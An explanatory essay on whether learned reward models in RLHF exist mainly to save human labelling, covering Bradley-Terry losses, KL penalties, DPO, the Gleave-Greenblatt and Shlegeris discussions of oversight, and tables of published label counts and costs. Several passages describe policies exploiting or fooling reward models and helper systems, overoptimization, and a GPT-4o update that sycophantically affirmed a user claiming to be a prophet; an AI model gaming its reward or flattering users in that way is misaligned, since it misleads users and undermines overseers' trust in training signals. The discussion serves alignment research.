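# Are learned reward models mainly a way to save human labelling? Label counts, query choice and the case for direct human judgment

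## How models are trained on human judgments, with and without a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using human judgments of their outputs. It is used for tasks where nobody can write a formula for success, such as summarising an article well or giving tactful advice. Early experiments applied it to video games and simulated robots, and it became famous when OpenAI named it as the method behind ChatGPT. Most versions train a reward model to predict human judgments and use its predictions to train the AI system. This lets a limited number of human judgments guide much more training. It is less clear whether the reward model has other benefits, and a developer with unlimited expert time might not build one.

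Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such predictor. The model in training, called the policy, produces outputs by trial and error. Each complete output or episode, called a rollout, receives a reward, which is a number that measures how well it went. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that rollouts with high rewards become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. A line of code can compute that reward without human judgment. For a language model, a rollout is one prompt plus one completion, and the reward usually covers the completion as a whole. The algorithm needs a reward for every rollout, even when the completion is a joke and no line of code can compute whether it is funny.

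Human judgment can enter training as demonstrations to imitate, as rewards given directly by people, through a reward model, or through direct preference optimization (DPO).

### Demonstrations and direct human reward

A model can learn by imitation, without a reward. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Developers call this supervised fine-tuning, and they normally do it before using any other method.

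Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that learning from demonstrations works only where someone can supply good ones, that it has difficulty outperforming the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A person may recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot without knowing how to steer the robot through one. According to Lambert, imitation pulls each token towards one given answer, while a judgment applies to the whole response and also marks what the model should avoid.

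In direct human reward, a person judges every rollout that earns a reward, and the score goes straight to the learning algorithm. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that a reinforcement learning algorithm can use numerical ratings as they are. COACH (MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) comes close to this method. A trainer's praise or criticism adjusts the policy, which learns only in episodes where the trainer gives feedback. The older method TAMER is a borderline case. Kaufmann and colleagues list it among methods that learn directly from human rewards, but it fits a model to the trainer's scores, so it contains a simple reward model.

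Kaufmann and colleagues give three reasons why direct human reward is usually impractical. Someone has to supply a reward at least once per episode, which is a great deal of work. The algorithm needs the reward immediately, so learning stalls until it arrives. And people find it hard to give consistent numbers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues object only to the expense, calling the direct approach "prohibitively expensive".

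### The reward-model loop

With a reward model, people judge a sample of the rollouts and a network scores the rest. The procedure runs as a loop:

1. The policy produces two or more outputs for the same prompt.
2. A person says which output is better.
3. Developers fit the reward model to these comparisons. It is usually a copy of the language model with one extra layer, which turns a prompt and an output into a single number.
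4. The policy generates new rollouts, the reward model scores every one, and the reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy on those scores.
5. People compare outputs from the changed policy, and the loop starts again.

People could rate outputs in the second step, but comparisons are more common. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that ranking outputs takes less effort than scoring them precisely and produces fewer inconsistencies. Ranking also yields more data, since a ranking of N outputs contains N(N−1)/2 comparisons, or six for four outputs.

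A comparison names a winner without saying by how much it won, so developers need a rule that turns winners into scores. The usual rule is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a hidden score r and sets the probability of a preference as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. For each comparison, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

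loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

If the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 7.39 / 10.11, which is 73%. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training pulls the two scores towards each other. If a hundred people judge the pair and 73 choose A, a gap of 1 between the scores already fits their answers almost perfectly, so training on this pair would barely change it. The fitted score is therefore a kind of average over people who disagree. It also has no natural zero, because adding 10 to both scores changes no prediction.

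Human labelling and policy training need not be synchronized, which Kaufmann and colleagues treat as a defining feature of the approach. The policy can keep training against the current reward model while people are still submitting comparisons, and nobody has to watch continuously.

### The penalty for straying

A reward model is reliable, at best, on outputs that resemble those people have judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, which is usually the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

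objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single output, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model. If β is 0.1, an output that is now four times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.14 points of reward.

According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), this penalty is meant to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety by preventing the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. If people judged every rollout, the reward model's accuracy would no longer be a concern, but the policy could still collapse onto whatever answer a human judge likes best.

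### Direct preference optimization

DPO drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning along with it. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known mathematical result. For any reward r, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has an exact form: take the starting model's probability for each output, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the same equation recovers the reward from the policy:

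r(output) = β × log(policy probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the starting model and the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio of chosen output − β × log-ratio of rejected output)

Here "log-ratio" is the logarithm in the previous formula, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implied scores then differ by 0.14, which gives a predicted preference of only 53%, so the loss keeps pushing the two apart. It pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The loss has no explicit penalty because, as *A Survey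 of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, including the starting model in the loss penalizes the policy implicitly.

DPO still fits a predictor of human choices, but the policy and the predictor are now one network. The subtitle of the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is therefore a fair description. A developer can switch from a separate reward model to DPO without collecting more human judgments, which complicates the idea that reward models exist because labels are scarce.

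In its original form, DPO learns only from pairs that people have already judged, whereas a separate reward model can score any number of outputs that nobody has looked at. Lambert reports that several comparisons put DPO "a hair behind" methods that use reinforcement learning. One proposed explanation is that DPO's training pairs come from earlier versions of the policy or from other models. Later variants generate new outputs during training and collect new preferences on them, so they again need a judge who is available while training runs.

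### Fixed and fresh judgments, proxy and gold reward

That difference in timing matters for every method that learns from judgments. A fixed set of judgments, gathered before training, covers the outputs of the model that produced them. As training changes the policy, its new outputs may look quite unlike any in the set. Fresh judgments are those that people make during training, on the current policy's outputs. In commercial practice, judgments vary in how fresh they are. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a data vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks, so even the newest comparisons can be of outputs from an earlier version of the policy.

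Training optimizes a proxy reward, which is meant to stand for the gold reward. The gold reward, which Chaudhari and colleagues call the "oracular" reward, is the score that would exactly reflect people's preferences for any output. Nobody can look up that score, and although developers can check that the proxy has risen, they learn little from this if the proxy is wrong about the outputs being scored.

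People will judge only a tiny fraction of the replies a language model could give, so a reward model fitted to their judgments can be wrong about many of the rest. LLaMA, for example, chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which allows roughly 10^45 replies of just ten tokens. Many different reward models can fit the same human judgments perfectly and still score all other replies differently. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the fitted model often assigns incorrect rewards to outputs unlike those in its training data.

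Overoptimization occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. For example, if a reward model gives high scores to long, confident answers, the policy will keep making its answers longer and more confident after this stops making them more helpful.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy has improved at the task it was given, but that task differed slightly from the intended one. DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, are also prone to overoptimization.

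### What "free" would mean

Whether anyone would still train a reward model if expert judgments were "free" depends on what that word means. It could mean that judgments have no price, arrive without delay, or contain no error. These senses roughly correspond to the three obstacles to direct human reward that Kaufmann and colleagues named, and removing one obstacle doesn't remove the others.

A developer could want a reward model for its speed even if expert judgments were free and unlimited. A reward model scores an answer almost at once, whereas with direct human reward each update of the policy has to wait for experts to judge what the policy has just produced. More experts can judge more rollouts in parallel, but they can't shorten the time that a single judgment takes. As a hypothetical example, if an expert needs half an hour to check one answer, a run of 1,000 successive updates spends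 500 hours waiting, or about three weeks.

Instant judgments would remove that reason, but they could still be wrong. Some errors are random, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in their reward model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. A model fitted to many judgments can average out such noise, whereas a policy that learns directly from one judgment per rollout is updated on each mistake. Averaging does not remove errors that most judges share. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it affirmed a user who claimed to be "god" and a "prophet". Lambert observes that preference data can reinforce this kind of behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. A reward model trained on such data would pass on the bias just as much as direct reward from the same people would.

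A human judge who charged nothing, answered instantly and never made mistakes would amount to the gold reward on demand. People who ask whether reward models would still be useful if expert time were cheap usually assume away only the price, not the delay or the error.

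## The cost-saving argument for reward models and the rival explanations

Saving human labour is the oldest reason for training a reward model, and many researchers still give it first. Others point to benefits that seem to have little to do with cost, such as evening out the mistakes of individual judges or screening answers while a system is in use. One way to test these claims is to ask whether a developer would still want a network that predicts human judgments if those judgments were free.

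### Christiano's argument from expense

Before running the experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, its first author, Paul Christiano, made the economic argument in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital. In image classification, he notes, people label a set of pictures once and developers can train any number of models on it. Judgments of a model's own outputs are harder to reuse. If people score a question-answering system's answers, the scores apply to those answers, but a different system, or the same system after more training, will answer differently. People therefore have to keep judging throughout training and start again with the next system.

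Christiano suggests three ways to reduce the human feedback needed. Developers can train an evaluator to predict people's ratings, and use it to train the question-answering system while both are still learning. They can use active learning, asking people only about the cases likely to be most informative. They can also use semi-supervised learning, which combines the scarce human feedback with plentiful existing data. He leaves open whether the evaluator should learn from scores or comparisons, but sees one advantage in comparisons, because people can keep judging which of two answers is better as the system improves, without having to adjust what counts as a seven out of ten.

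The evaluator is effectively a reward model, though Christiano doesn't call it that, and he introduces it as "one way to reduce human involvement". He doesn't claim that it would judge better than people. He thinks that more human involvement tends to make AI systems easier to control, and he wants cheaper feedback so that developers can afford methods that use a lot of it. If judgments were free, his case for the evaluator would no longer apply, but his point about comparisons would still hold, because people who judge every answer themselves also have to keep their standards steady.

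In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to considered training on expensive human evaluations impractical. He wanted to show that it could work because he expected simple human judgment to run into trouble eventually. The more elaborate schemes he was considering, such as debates between AI systems in front of a human judge, would also have to learn a reward from "an expensive overseer". On this view, even if ordinary judgments became free, developers would have good reason to switch to slower, more careful ones, which would also be scarce.

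*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* makes the stronger claim that all available human labour would be insufficient for robust alignment. If that is right, the limit is the supply of people, and a lower price wouldn't remove it. But the claim is hard to assess without an estimate of how many judgments robust alignment would take.

### Gleave and Greenblatt on dropping the reward model

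A reward model may save labour, but it also gives the policy something to exploit, as the research organisation FAR AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for aligning a main AI system rely on helper systems to train or check it, and the main system may learn to fool the helpers. The post rates this risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, because the policy gains directly from any output that the reward model overrates. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation, which gives the policy little incentive to fool the helpers.

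In the discussion under the post, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a reward model with such weaknesses mostly just needs more judgments. When the policy produces an output that the reward model wrongly scores highly, people see it among the outputs they judge and mark it down. Developers then retrain the reward model, and the policy has to find another weakness. In Greenblatt's view, the reward model only has to be roughly right about what the current policy produces until the next batch of judgments.

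Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR AI, largely accepted this. In his restatement, developers could in principle do reinforcement learning with human feedback alone, but a learned reward model lets them use less of it. The drawback is that the model sometimes fails to predict what a person would have said.

Gleave also said that a reward model would no longer be worth having if it learned too little from each correction. Suppose a policy can fool the reward model with any mixture of 20 stylistic tricks. If each correction teaches the model that one trick is worthless wherever it appears, about 20 corrections are enough. If each correction teaches it about only one particular mixture, it needs 2^20 corrections, or about a million. Gleave called the first case linear and the second exponential. In the exponential case, he said, developers might as well drop the reward model and train the policy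 directly on human feedback.

The two disagreed about which case is closer to the truth. Greenblatt pointed out that RLHF is commercially popular, that the number of judgments seems manageable, and that larger models appear to need fewer. Gleave replied that current models are better than imitations of internet text, which is a low bar, and that researchers mostly see the tasks on which RLHF succeeded. He expected trouble when developers want a model to do something its original training did not teach it. Training would then take many more steps, people could not supply fresh judgments fast enough, and the policy would exploit the reward model in the meantime. Neither had measurements to settle the disagreement, and Gleave remarked that such discussions are tricky without numbers.

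Greenblatt also suggested that DPO would remove the problem, since it has no separate reward model to attack. Gleave suspected that the problem would remain in an implicit form. Lambert reports that DPO is also prone to overoptimization, which supports Gleave's view.

When they discussed training, both men treated the reward model mainly as a way to save judgments, but they were arguing about its weaknesses and had little reason to list its strengths. Gleave also proposed a procedure that uses extra judgments to improve the reward model instead of replacing it. Developers train the policy on the current reward model, have people judge the results, and update the reward model. They then return the policy to its last checkpoint and repeat the training, so that the final policy keeps nothing it learned by exploiting the earlier reward model. Gleave expected this to be safer than ordinary RLHF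 but to take many more judgments. A developer who got judgments for free could follow this procedure and would still be using a reward model.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Chaudhari and colleagues say that a reward model serves two purposes. It turns RLHF into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and it reduces the cost of collecting feedback during training. The first purpose seems independent of cost, because a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for each rollout and a comparison only identifies the preferred one. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that developers who collect comparisons must learn a reward model, though those who collect ratings need not.

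This conclusion is too strong. Developers do have to convert comparisons into numbers, but with unlimited human judgments they could do it by counting. Suppose people compare each new answer with 20 reference answers to the same prompt. An answer that beats 15 of them earns a reward of 0.75, without a network predicting it. The developer would need better reference answers once the policy beat all 20, and each reward would take 20 judgments. The main objections to this method are therefore that it is expensive and slow, so developers need a reward model for the conversion mostly to save human labelling.

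The second purpose depends on an assumption about generalization. Chaudhari and colleagues assume that as the number of judgments grows, a reward model's errors on examples outside the training data shrink faster than a policy's, because predicting a verdict is usually simpler than generating a good output. In a hypothetical case, a reward model might need 10,000 comparisons to learn to recognise a good summary, while a policy would need a million judged summaries to learn to write one. It would then make sense to train the reward model first and have it judge the million summaries.

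Chaudhari and colleagues assume this without testing it, and theorists have since tried to establish when it holds. Chaudhari and colleagues also warn that reward models can misjudge unfamiliar outputs, which is a reason for caution. Whether or not the premise holds, it matters only while human judgments are scarce, because a developer who could get a million summaries judged for free wouldn't need to know which network learns faster.

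### Averaging out noise

A reward model can average out random mistakes in human judgments, but a developer who got judgments for free could get the same benefit by asking more people. If each judge independently picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, a majority of nine judges will pick it about 90% of the time. Random errors also tend to cancel out over many policy updates, although they slow training.

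The reward model has the advantage of averaging over similar outputs. If it has been trained on hundreds of judgments of polite refusals, one careless judgment of another polite refusal has little effect, even if only one person judged that answer. This is another way to save labour, because researchers don't have to ask nine people about every answer.

Averaging can also remove information that a developer wants to keep. Chaudhari and colleagues distinguish differences between people from changes in the same person's preferences from one occasion to another. A standard reward model reduces both to a single score, which may match no individual's preferences. If half the judges love a sarcastic answer and half hate it, the model may give it the same middling score as an answer that everyone finds acceptable. A panel that judged the answer directly would reveal the split, and the developer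 could then decide how to handle it. Developers can also build reward models that predict a distribution of scores, but this requires judgments from enough different people.

### Speed, a fixed standard and use after training

Human feedback takes time even when experts give it for free. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed reward models as a general way to get AI systems to do what their users intend in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The first advantage they list is that the user does not have to give feedback on every interaction. They mention Atari games, which can take an agent weeks of real time to learn. Watching three weeks of continuous play would fill 63 eight-hour shifts. Many viewers could share the work, but the agent would still have to wait for their feedback.

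Reward models have a second advantage, unrelated to saving labour. When a system misbehaves, developers with a separate reward model can check whether the reward was wrong or the policy failed to pursue it. They can also run the same reward model on the same output repeatedly and get the same score, which makes it easier to compare two training runs. A person may judge the same answer differently on different days. Leike and colleagues add that if developers understand the reward function, they know what the agent is optimizing for. A reward function that is a large neural network is hard to understand, though, whereas a human judge can at least explain a verdict. Still, even if human judgments cost nothing, they would not by themselves provide a fixed standard.

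The other two advantages on their list do not require a learned reward model. One is that developers can swap in a more capable agent when one becomes available, which they could also do if people judged every rollout. The other is that users don't have to solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which of an agent's many actions led to a good or bad result. If users judge only the result, the learning algorithm can handle this problem with or without a reward model.

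Developers can also use a reward model after training, to choose the best of several candidate answers or to block a dangerous one. If a service received a million prompts a day and generated four candidate answers to each, reviewing every candidate for one minute would take more than 8,000 people working eight-hour days, and every user would have to wait for a verdict. This would be impractical even if the reviewers were volunteers. Greenblatt noted in his exchange with Gleave that a reward model which was always correct would be enough to prevent high-stakes failures by filtering outputs in this way. But filtering requires far more reliability than training does, because people can correct a training mistake in the next round but may be unable to undo a disastrous action that the filter approves.

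### Tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate

Introductions to RLHF often explain it with tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not perform it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, where "easier" can mean needing less labour or fewer insights. They acknowledge exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it, but argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

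Christiano's essay describes two useful behaviours that a system won't learn by only imitating human answers. One is admitting ignorance, sometimes even about common-sense facts, which a system needs to do if it makes mistakes no person would make. Human answers won't teach it this because the people who wrote them knew those facts. The other is giving an incomplete but useful answer when it can't manage a good one. People can reward both behaviours by scoring the system's own answers.

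These are good arguments for using judgments instead of demonstrations, but not for predicting the judgments with a network. Someone who can't do a backflip can still watch every attempt by a simulated robot and reward the best ones. When developers report that RLHF beats supervised fine-tuning, they have usually both replaced demonstrations with judgments and used a reward model to produce most of those judgments, so the improvement could come entirely from the switch to judgments.

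This argument and the premise of Chaudhari and colleagues both hold that judging is simpler than doing, but Leike and colleagues' assumption is about what people find easy, while the premise is about what networks can learn from few examples. These can differ. For example, most people can tell at once whether a joke is funny, but a network might need a great many of their verdicts to predict the next one.

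### Judgments that people cannot make unaided

Some outputs are too complex for a person to judge alone, however much the person is paid. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling for these cases. Developers first train agents on tasks that people can evaluate. Those agents then help people evaluate the outputs of the next agent, which can take on a harder task and later help with evaluation too. For example, someone who can't assess a long engineering design alone might manage it with one agent that checks the calculations and another that searches for similar designs that failed.

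Evaluators would still need this help if expert time were free. If no expert can spot the flaw in a design, a thousand unpaid experts will probably approve it too, and a reward model trained on their verdicts would learn to approve such designs. The improvement in judgment comes from the helpers, and developers could give each assisted verdict directly to the policy, without a reward model. The reward model is still useful in practice because each assisted verdict takes a person's time and several agents' computation, and the model lets developers use a small number of verdicts to score many rollouts. Leike and colleagues also want aligned agents to cost no more to train than other agents, so that nobody has an incentive to build unaligned ones.

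Gleave thought Greenblatt's reply was weakest in this setting. In ordinary RLHF, people can notice that the policy has exploited an error in the reward model and correct the error. They can't do this if they cannot judge the outputs, and more rounds of judgment won't help unless their assistants can be trusted.

### Oversight as a cost per action

Researchers disagree about how often people will face outputs they cannot judge. Buck Shlegeris argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that researchers think too much about the extreme case, usually a powerful AI whose actions people could never understand. He thinks it is more important to plan for an AI that takes a great many actions, each of which people could understand given enough time. Methods for overseeing such an AI are valuable because they produce better judgments for the same amount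 of human time.

A reply under the post gives the example of an AI fixing a bug. It writes code, runs tests and submits the change for review. The reviewer has to rate the work and decide whether it introduces a security hole, which may mean reading parts of the codebase and the full record of what the AI did. An expert could do this for one change, but probably not for every change the AI attempts during training.

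Shlegeris therefore asks how much human labour a developer can devote to each action. If a developer has 10,000 hours of expert time and training requires a million judgments, experts have 36 seconds for each one. If training requires only 1,000, they have ten hours for each, which is long enough to study a complicated change to a program. Shlegeris suggests that reinforcement learning may need less data as models grow, and that developers may then do best with far fewer judgments than they use today and far more labour on each. He presents this as a possibility that needs research. A commenter pointed to one experiment in which larger reinforcement learning models learned from less data, though in a setting with several agents.

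If he is right, one of the main reasons for reward models would weaken even if expert time stayed just as expensive. A reward model saves labour because training involves far more rollouts than people can judge. If a policy could learn from 1,000 rollouts, experts could judge all of them. Gleave similarly said that a sufficiently sample-efficient reinforcement learning method would let people label the rollouts directly. This argument applies only if training needs fewer rollouts. If developers still needed a million rollouts but could train an accurate reward model on 1,000 careful judgments, the reward model would be even more useful.

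Shlegeris acknowledges that some actions could be so subtle that overseeing them would take more than the AI project's whole budget, in which case it makes no difference whether people could understand them in principle. He replies that developers will probably have to oversee many actions and probably won't spend anything close to the whole budget on each one. He also expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than humans. He thinks an ordinary review could very plausibly miss a dangerous action by one of these models, but finds it implausible that the entire project would miss it if everyone investigated.

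The reply is persuasive for the period Shlegeris has in mind, but it does not answer the objection for later, much more capable systems. It also depends on people judging an output better when they spend longer on it, which may not hold when the output is misleading. Shlegeris calls for experiments on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, for example when people search code for deliberately planted weaknesses.

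He also separates two ways oversight can fall short. Throughput is too low when a fixed budget doesn't buy enough judgments, and latency is too high when the judgments arrive too late. Late judgments make training on the policy's current outputs less effective and leave a working system idle while it waits for approval. Free expert time would raise throughput, but it would not shorten a ten-hour review.

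## How many human judgments published training runs used, and what they cost

Several developers have published enough figures to show how much labelling a reward model saves, as measured by the ratio of rollouts to human judgments. If a policy trains on a million rollouts and people supply 10,000 judgments, there are 100 rollouts for each judgment. If the two numbers are close, people could have judged every rollout with about the same effort, and saving labour would be a poor explanation for using a reward model in that run.

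### The published counts

The earliest experiments saved the most human labelling. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 comparisons for each simulated-robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. People compared clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds over each pair. They saw less than 1% of what the agent did, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that the method reduced human input by roughly three orders of magnitude.

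Language models came next. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. The style tasks took 5,000 judgments and the summaries 60,000, and in each judgment a person picked the best of four texts. The policies trained on 2 million rollouts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and trained for a million rollouts. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, split whole novels into passages and trained a model to summarise the passages, then to summarise the summaries. They used about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, and their reinforcement learning runs lasted at most 200,000 rollouts.

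Later projects trained general assistants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta published *Llama 2*. Two datasets from 2025 were made for training reward models, not for training one particular policy. People made the judgments in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, language models made most of the judgments, guided by a smaller set that people had checked.

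The rows up to 2023 show what developers did with models far weaker than today's. A dash marks a figure that is missing or not comparable.

| Work | Year | Task | Judgments | Who judged | Demonstrations written for the project | Rollouts in one training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 (history) | Simulated robots; Atari games | 700; 5,500 per task | People | None | — |
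| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 (history) | Story style | 5,000 choices among four | People | None | 2 million |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 (history) | Summaries | 60,000 choices among four | People | None | 2 million |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 (history) | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons | People | None | 1 million |
| Wu and colleagues | 2021 (history) | Summaries of novels | About 100,000, including demonstrations | People | Included in the previous figure | Up to 200,000 |
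| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | 2022 (history) | General assistant | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | People | About 13,000 | 256,000 |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 (history) | General assistant | About 160,000 comparisons | People | None | — |
| Touvron and colleagues (Llama 2) | 2023 (history) | General assistant | About 1.4 million comparisons | People | 27,540 | About 100,000 to 205,000 |
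| Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer3) | 2025 | General, code, science, many languages | About 40,000 comparisons | People | — | — |
| Liu and colleagues (Skywork) | 2025 | General | 26 million comparisons | Mostly language models | — | — |

The units differ from row to row. A choice among four texts gives a reward model more information than a choice between two. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so one ranking contains 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Totals can also include repeated questions. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five labellers each to measure agreement, and they count every answer. If that rate held throughout, 60,000 judgments cover about 50,000 different questions.

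The ratio of rollouts to judgments falls steeply down the table, from 400 for story style to 33 for the 2019 summaries, 15 for the Reddit summaries and about two for the novels. InstructGPT had roughly eight rollouts for each ranking, but a labeller had to read at least four answers to produce a ranking. Its labellers therefore read between 130,000 and 300,000 answers, about as many as the 256,000 that one training run produced. In Llama 2 the ratio is reversed, with at least seven human comparisons for every rollout in a single reinforcement learning run.

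On these figures, a reward model saved little or no labelling in a single run of the later projects, but no developer does only one run. Wu and colleagues trained models of two sizes over many rounds, and each time they fitted the reward model to all the judgments collected so far. Meta trained several versions of its chat model and also used its reward models to pick the best of many sampled answers, which adds outputs that the last column leaves out. A comparison can help train every later reward model, whereas a score given directly to a rollout has no further use once the policy has learned from it. If a developer repeated a run of 200,000 rollouts ten times with different settings, people judging directly would have to judge 2 million outputs. The saving in modern projects comes largely from this reuse, and it is much smaller than the thousandfold saving of 2017.

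One likely reason for the difference is that an Atari agent starts with no skill and needs a huge amount of practice, while a language model can already write a passable summary before reward training.

### What a demonstration costs compared with a comparison

Comparisons should take less time than demonstrations, since judging is usually easier than doing. Wu and colleagues timed both with the same trained labellers. The labellers took about 2.5 minutes to read a short passage from a novel, then another 4 to write a summary or 1.5 to choose between two summaries. Including reading, a demonstration took about 6.5 minutes and a single comparison about 4.

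The gap widens when labellers read a passage once and judge several times. They usually made three comparisons per passage, which spread the reading to about 0.8 minutes per comparison and gave an expected total of 2.3 minutes per comparison. The measured figure was 1.8 minutes, perhaps because the three comparisons involved only three summaries and the labeller did not have to digest a new one each time. Reusing the summaries slightly reduces the information collected, because three summaries can be ranked in only six ways, which is 2.58 bits, while three independent choices would carry up to three bits.

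Using one reading of a passage for several tasks did not work as well for demonstrations. When labellers wrote several summaries of the same passage, the summaries were too similar, and the team soon stopped asking for more than one.

At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the measured times come to about $2.20 for a demonstration and 60 cents for a comparison. Which is better value depends on how much a model learns from each. A demonstration can contain thousands of bits of information, while a comparison contains less than one. Wu and colleagues tested this on passages from the openings of books. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as a model that imitated 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data for both models, the one trained with comparisons was clearly better. So the first few thousand demonstrations are worth their price, but after that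 a model learns at least as much from a comparison, which takes about a third of the time. As in other such tests, the gain may come from the human verdicts rather than the reward model.

The same project made a much bigger saving by splitting the task into smaller ones. Labellers needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and more than an hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took. In the time labellers spent on 100,000 judgments and demonstrations, the team could have obtained summaries of at most 2,000 books.

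### Labour and computing bills

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues compare the costs of computing and human labelling for an Atari agent. Training took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor and cost about $25. The roughly 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit, since computing already cost about as much as labelling.

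The footnote also allows a rough estimate of how much labour the reward model saved. If it cut the human input by a factor of a thousand, then training an agent on one game without it would have taken 5,000 hours of labour and cost about $36,000, compared with $25 for computing. This is the strongest economic case for reward models, but it is based on unskilled work, since anyone can see which of two clips shows the better play.

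Judging summaries took more care. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of labeller hours, and that training their larger model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). They give no prices. If labelling cost $20 an hour and a GPU cost $2 an hour, the computing would come to about $15,000, and every thousand hours of labelling would add $20,000, so labour would cost far more than computing. The team could not afford to collect an equally large set of good demonstrations, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the comparisons.

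Much of the labour went into making the judgments trustworthy. In the earlier summarisation work, Ziegler and colleagues bought labels from Scale AI and sent questions out continuously while training ran. When choosing among four summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with Scale's labellers only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The labellers preferred its summaries to those written by people, and the researchers suspected that some labellers were just checking for copied sentences, because that is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

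Stiennon and colleagues responded by spending more on each judgment. They paid labellers by the hour, put them through a paid training course, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who performed worst. Labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. On a test set of comparisons between two summaries, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

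The team could have improved the labels further by asking three people each question. In the data with enough overlapping answers, the most common of three verdicts matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single verdict. They usually collected only one verdict because collecting three would have meant a third as many comparisons.

Commercial prices include more than wages. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture in his RLHF course, Lambert puts a typical contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Buyers discard much of the first batches while they work out what they want. Vendors have limited capacity and favour well-known customers with large budgets, and few teams have the staff to use everything they buy. If such a contract hypothetically produced 50,000 usable comparisons, each would cost $10, many times the 60 cents of labour in the calculation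 for novels.

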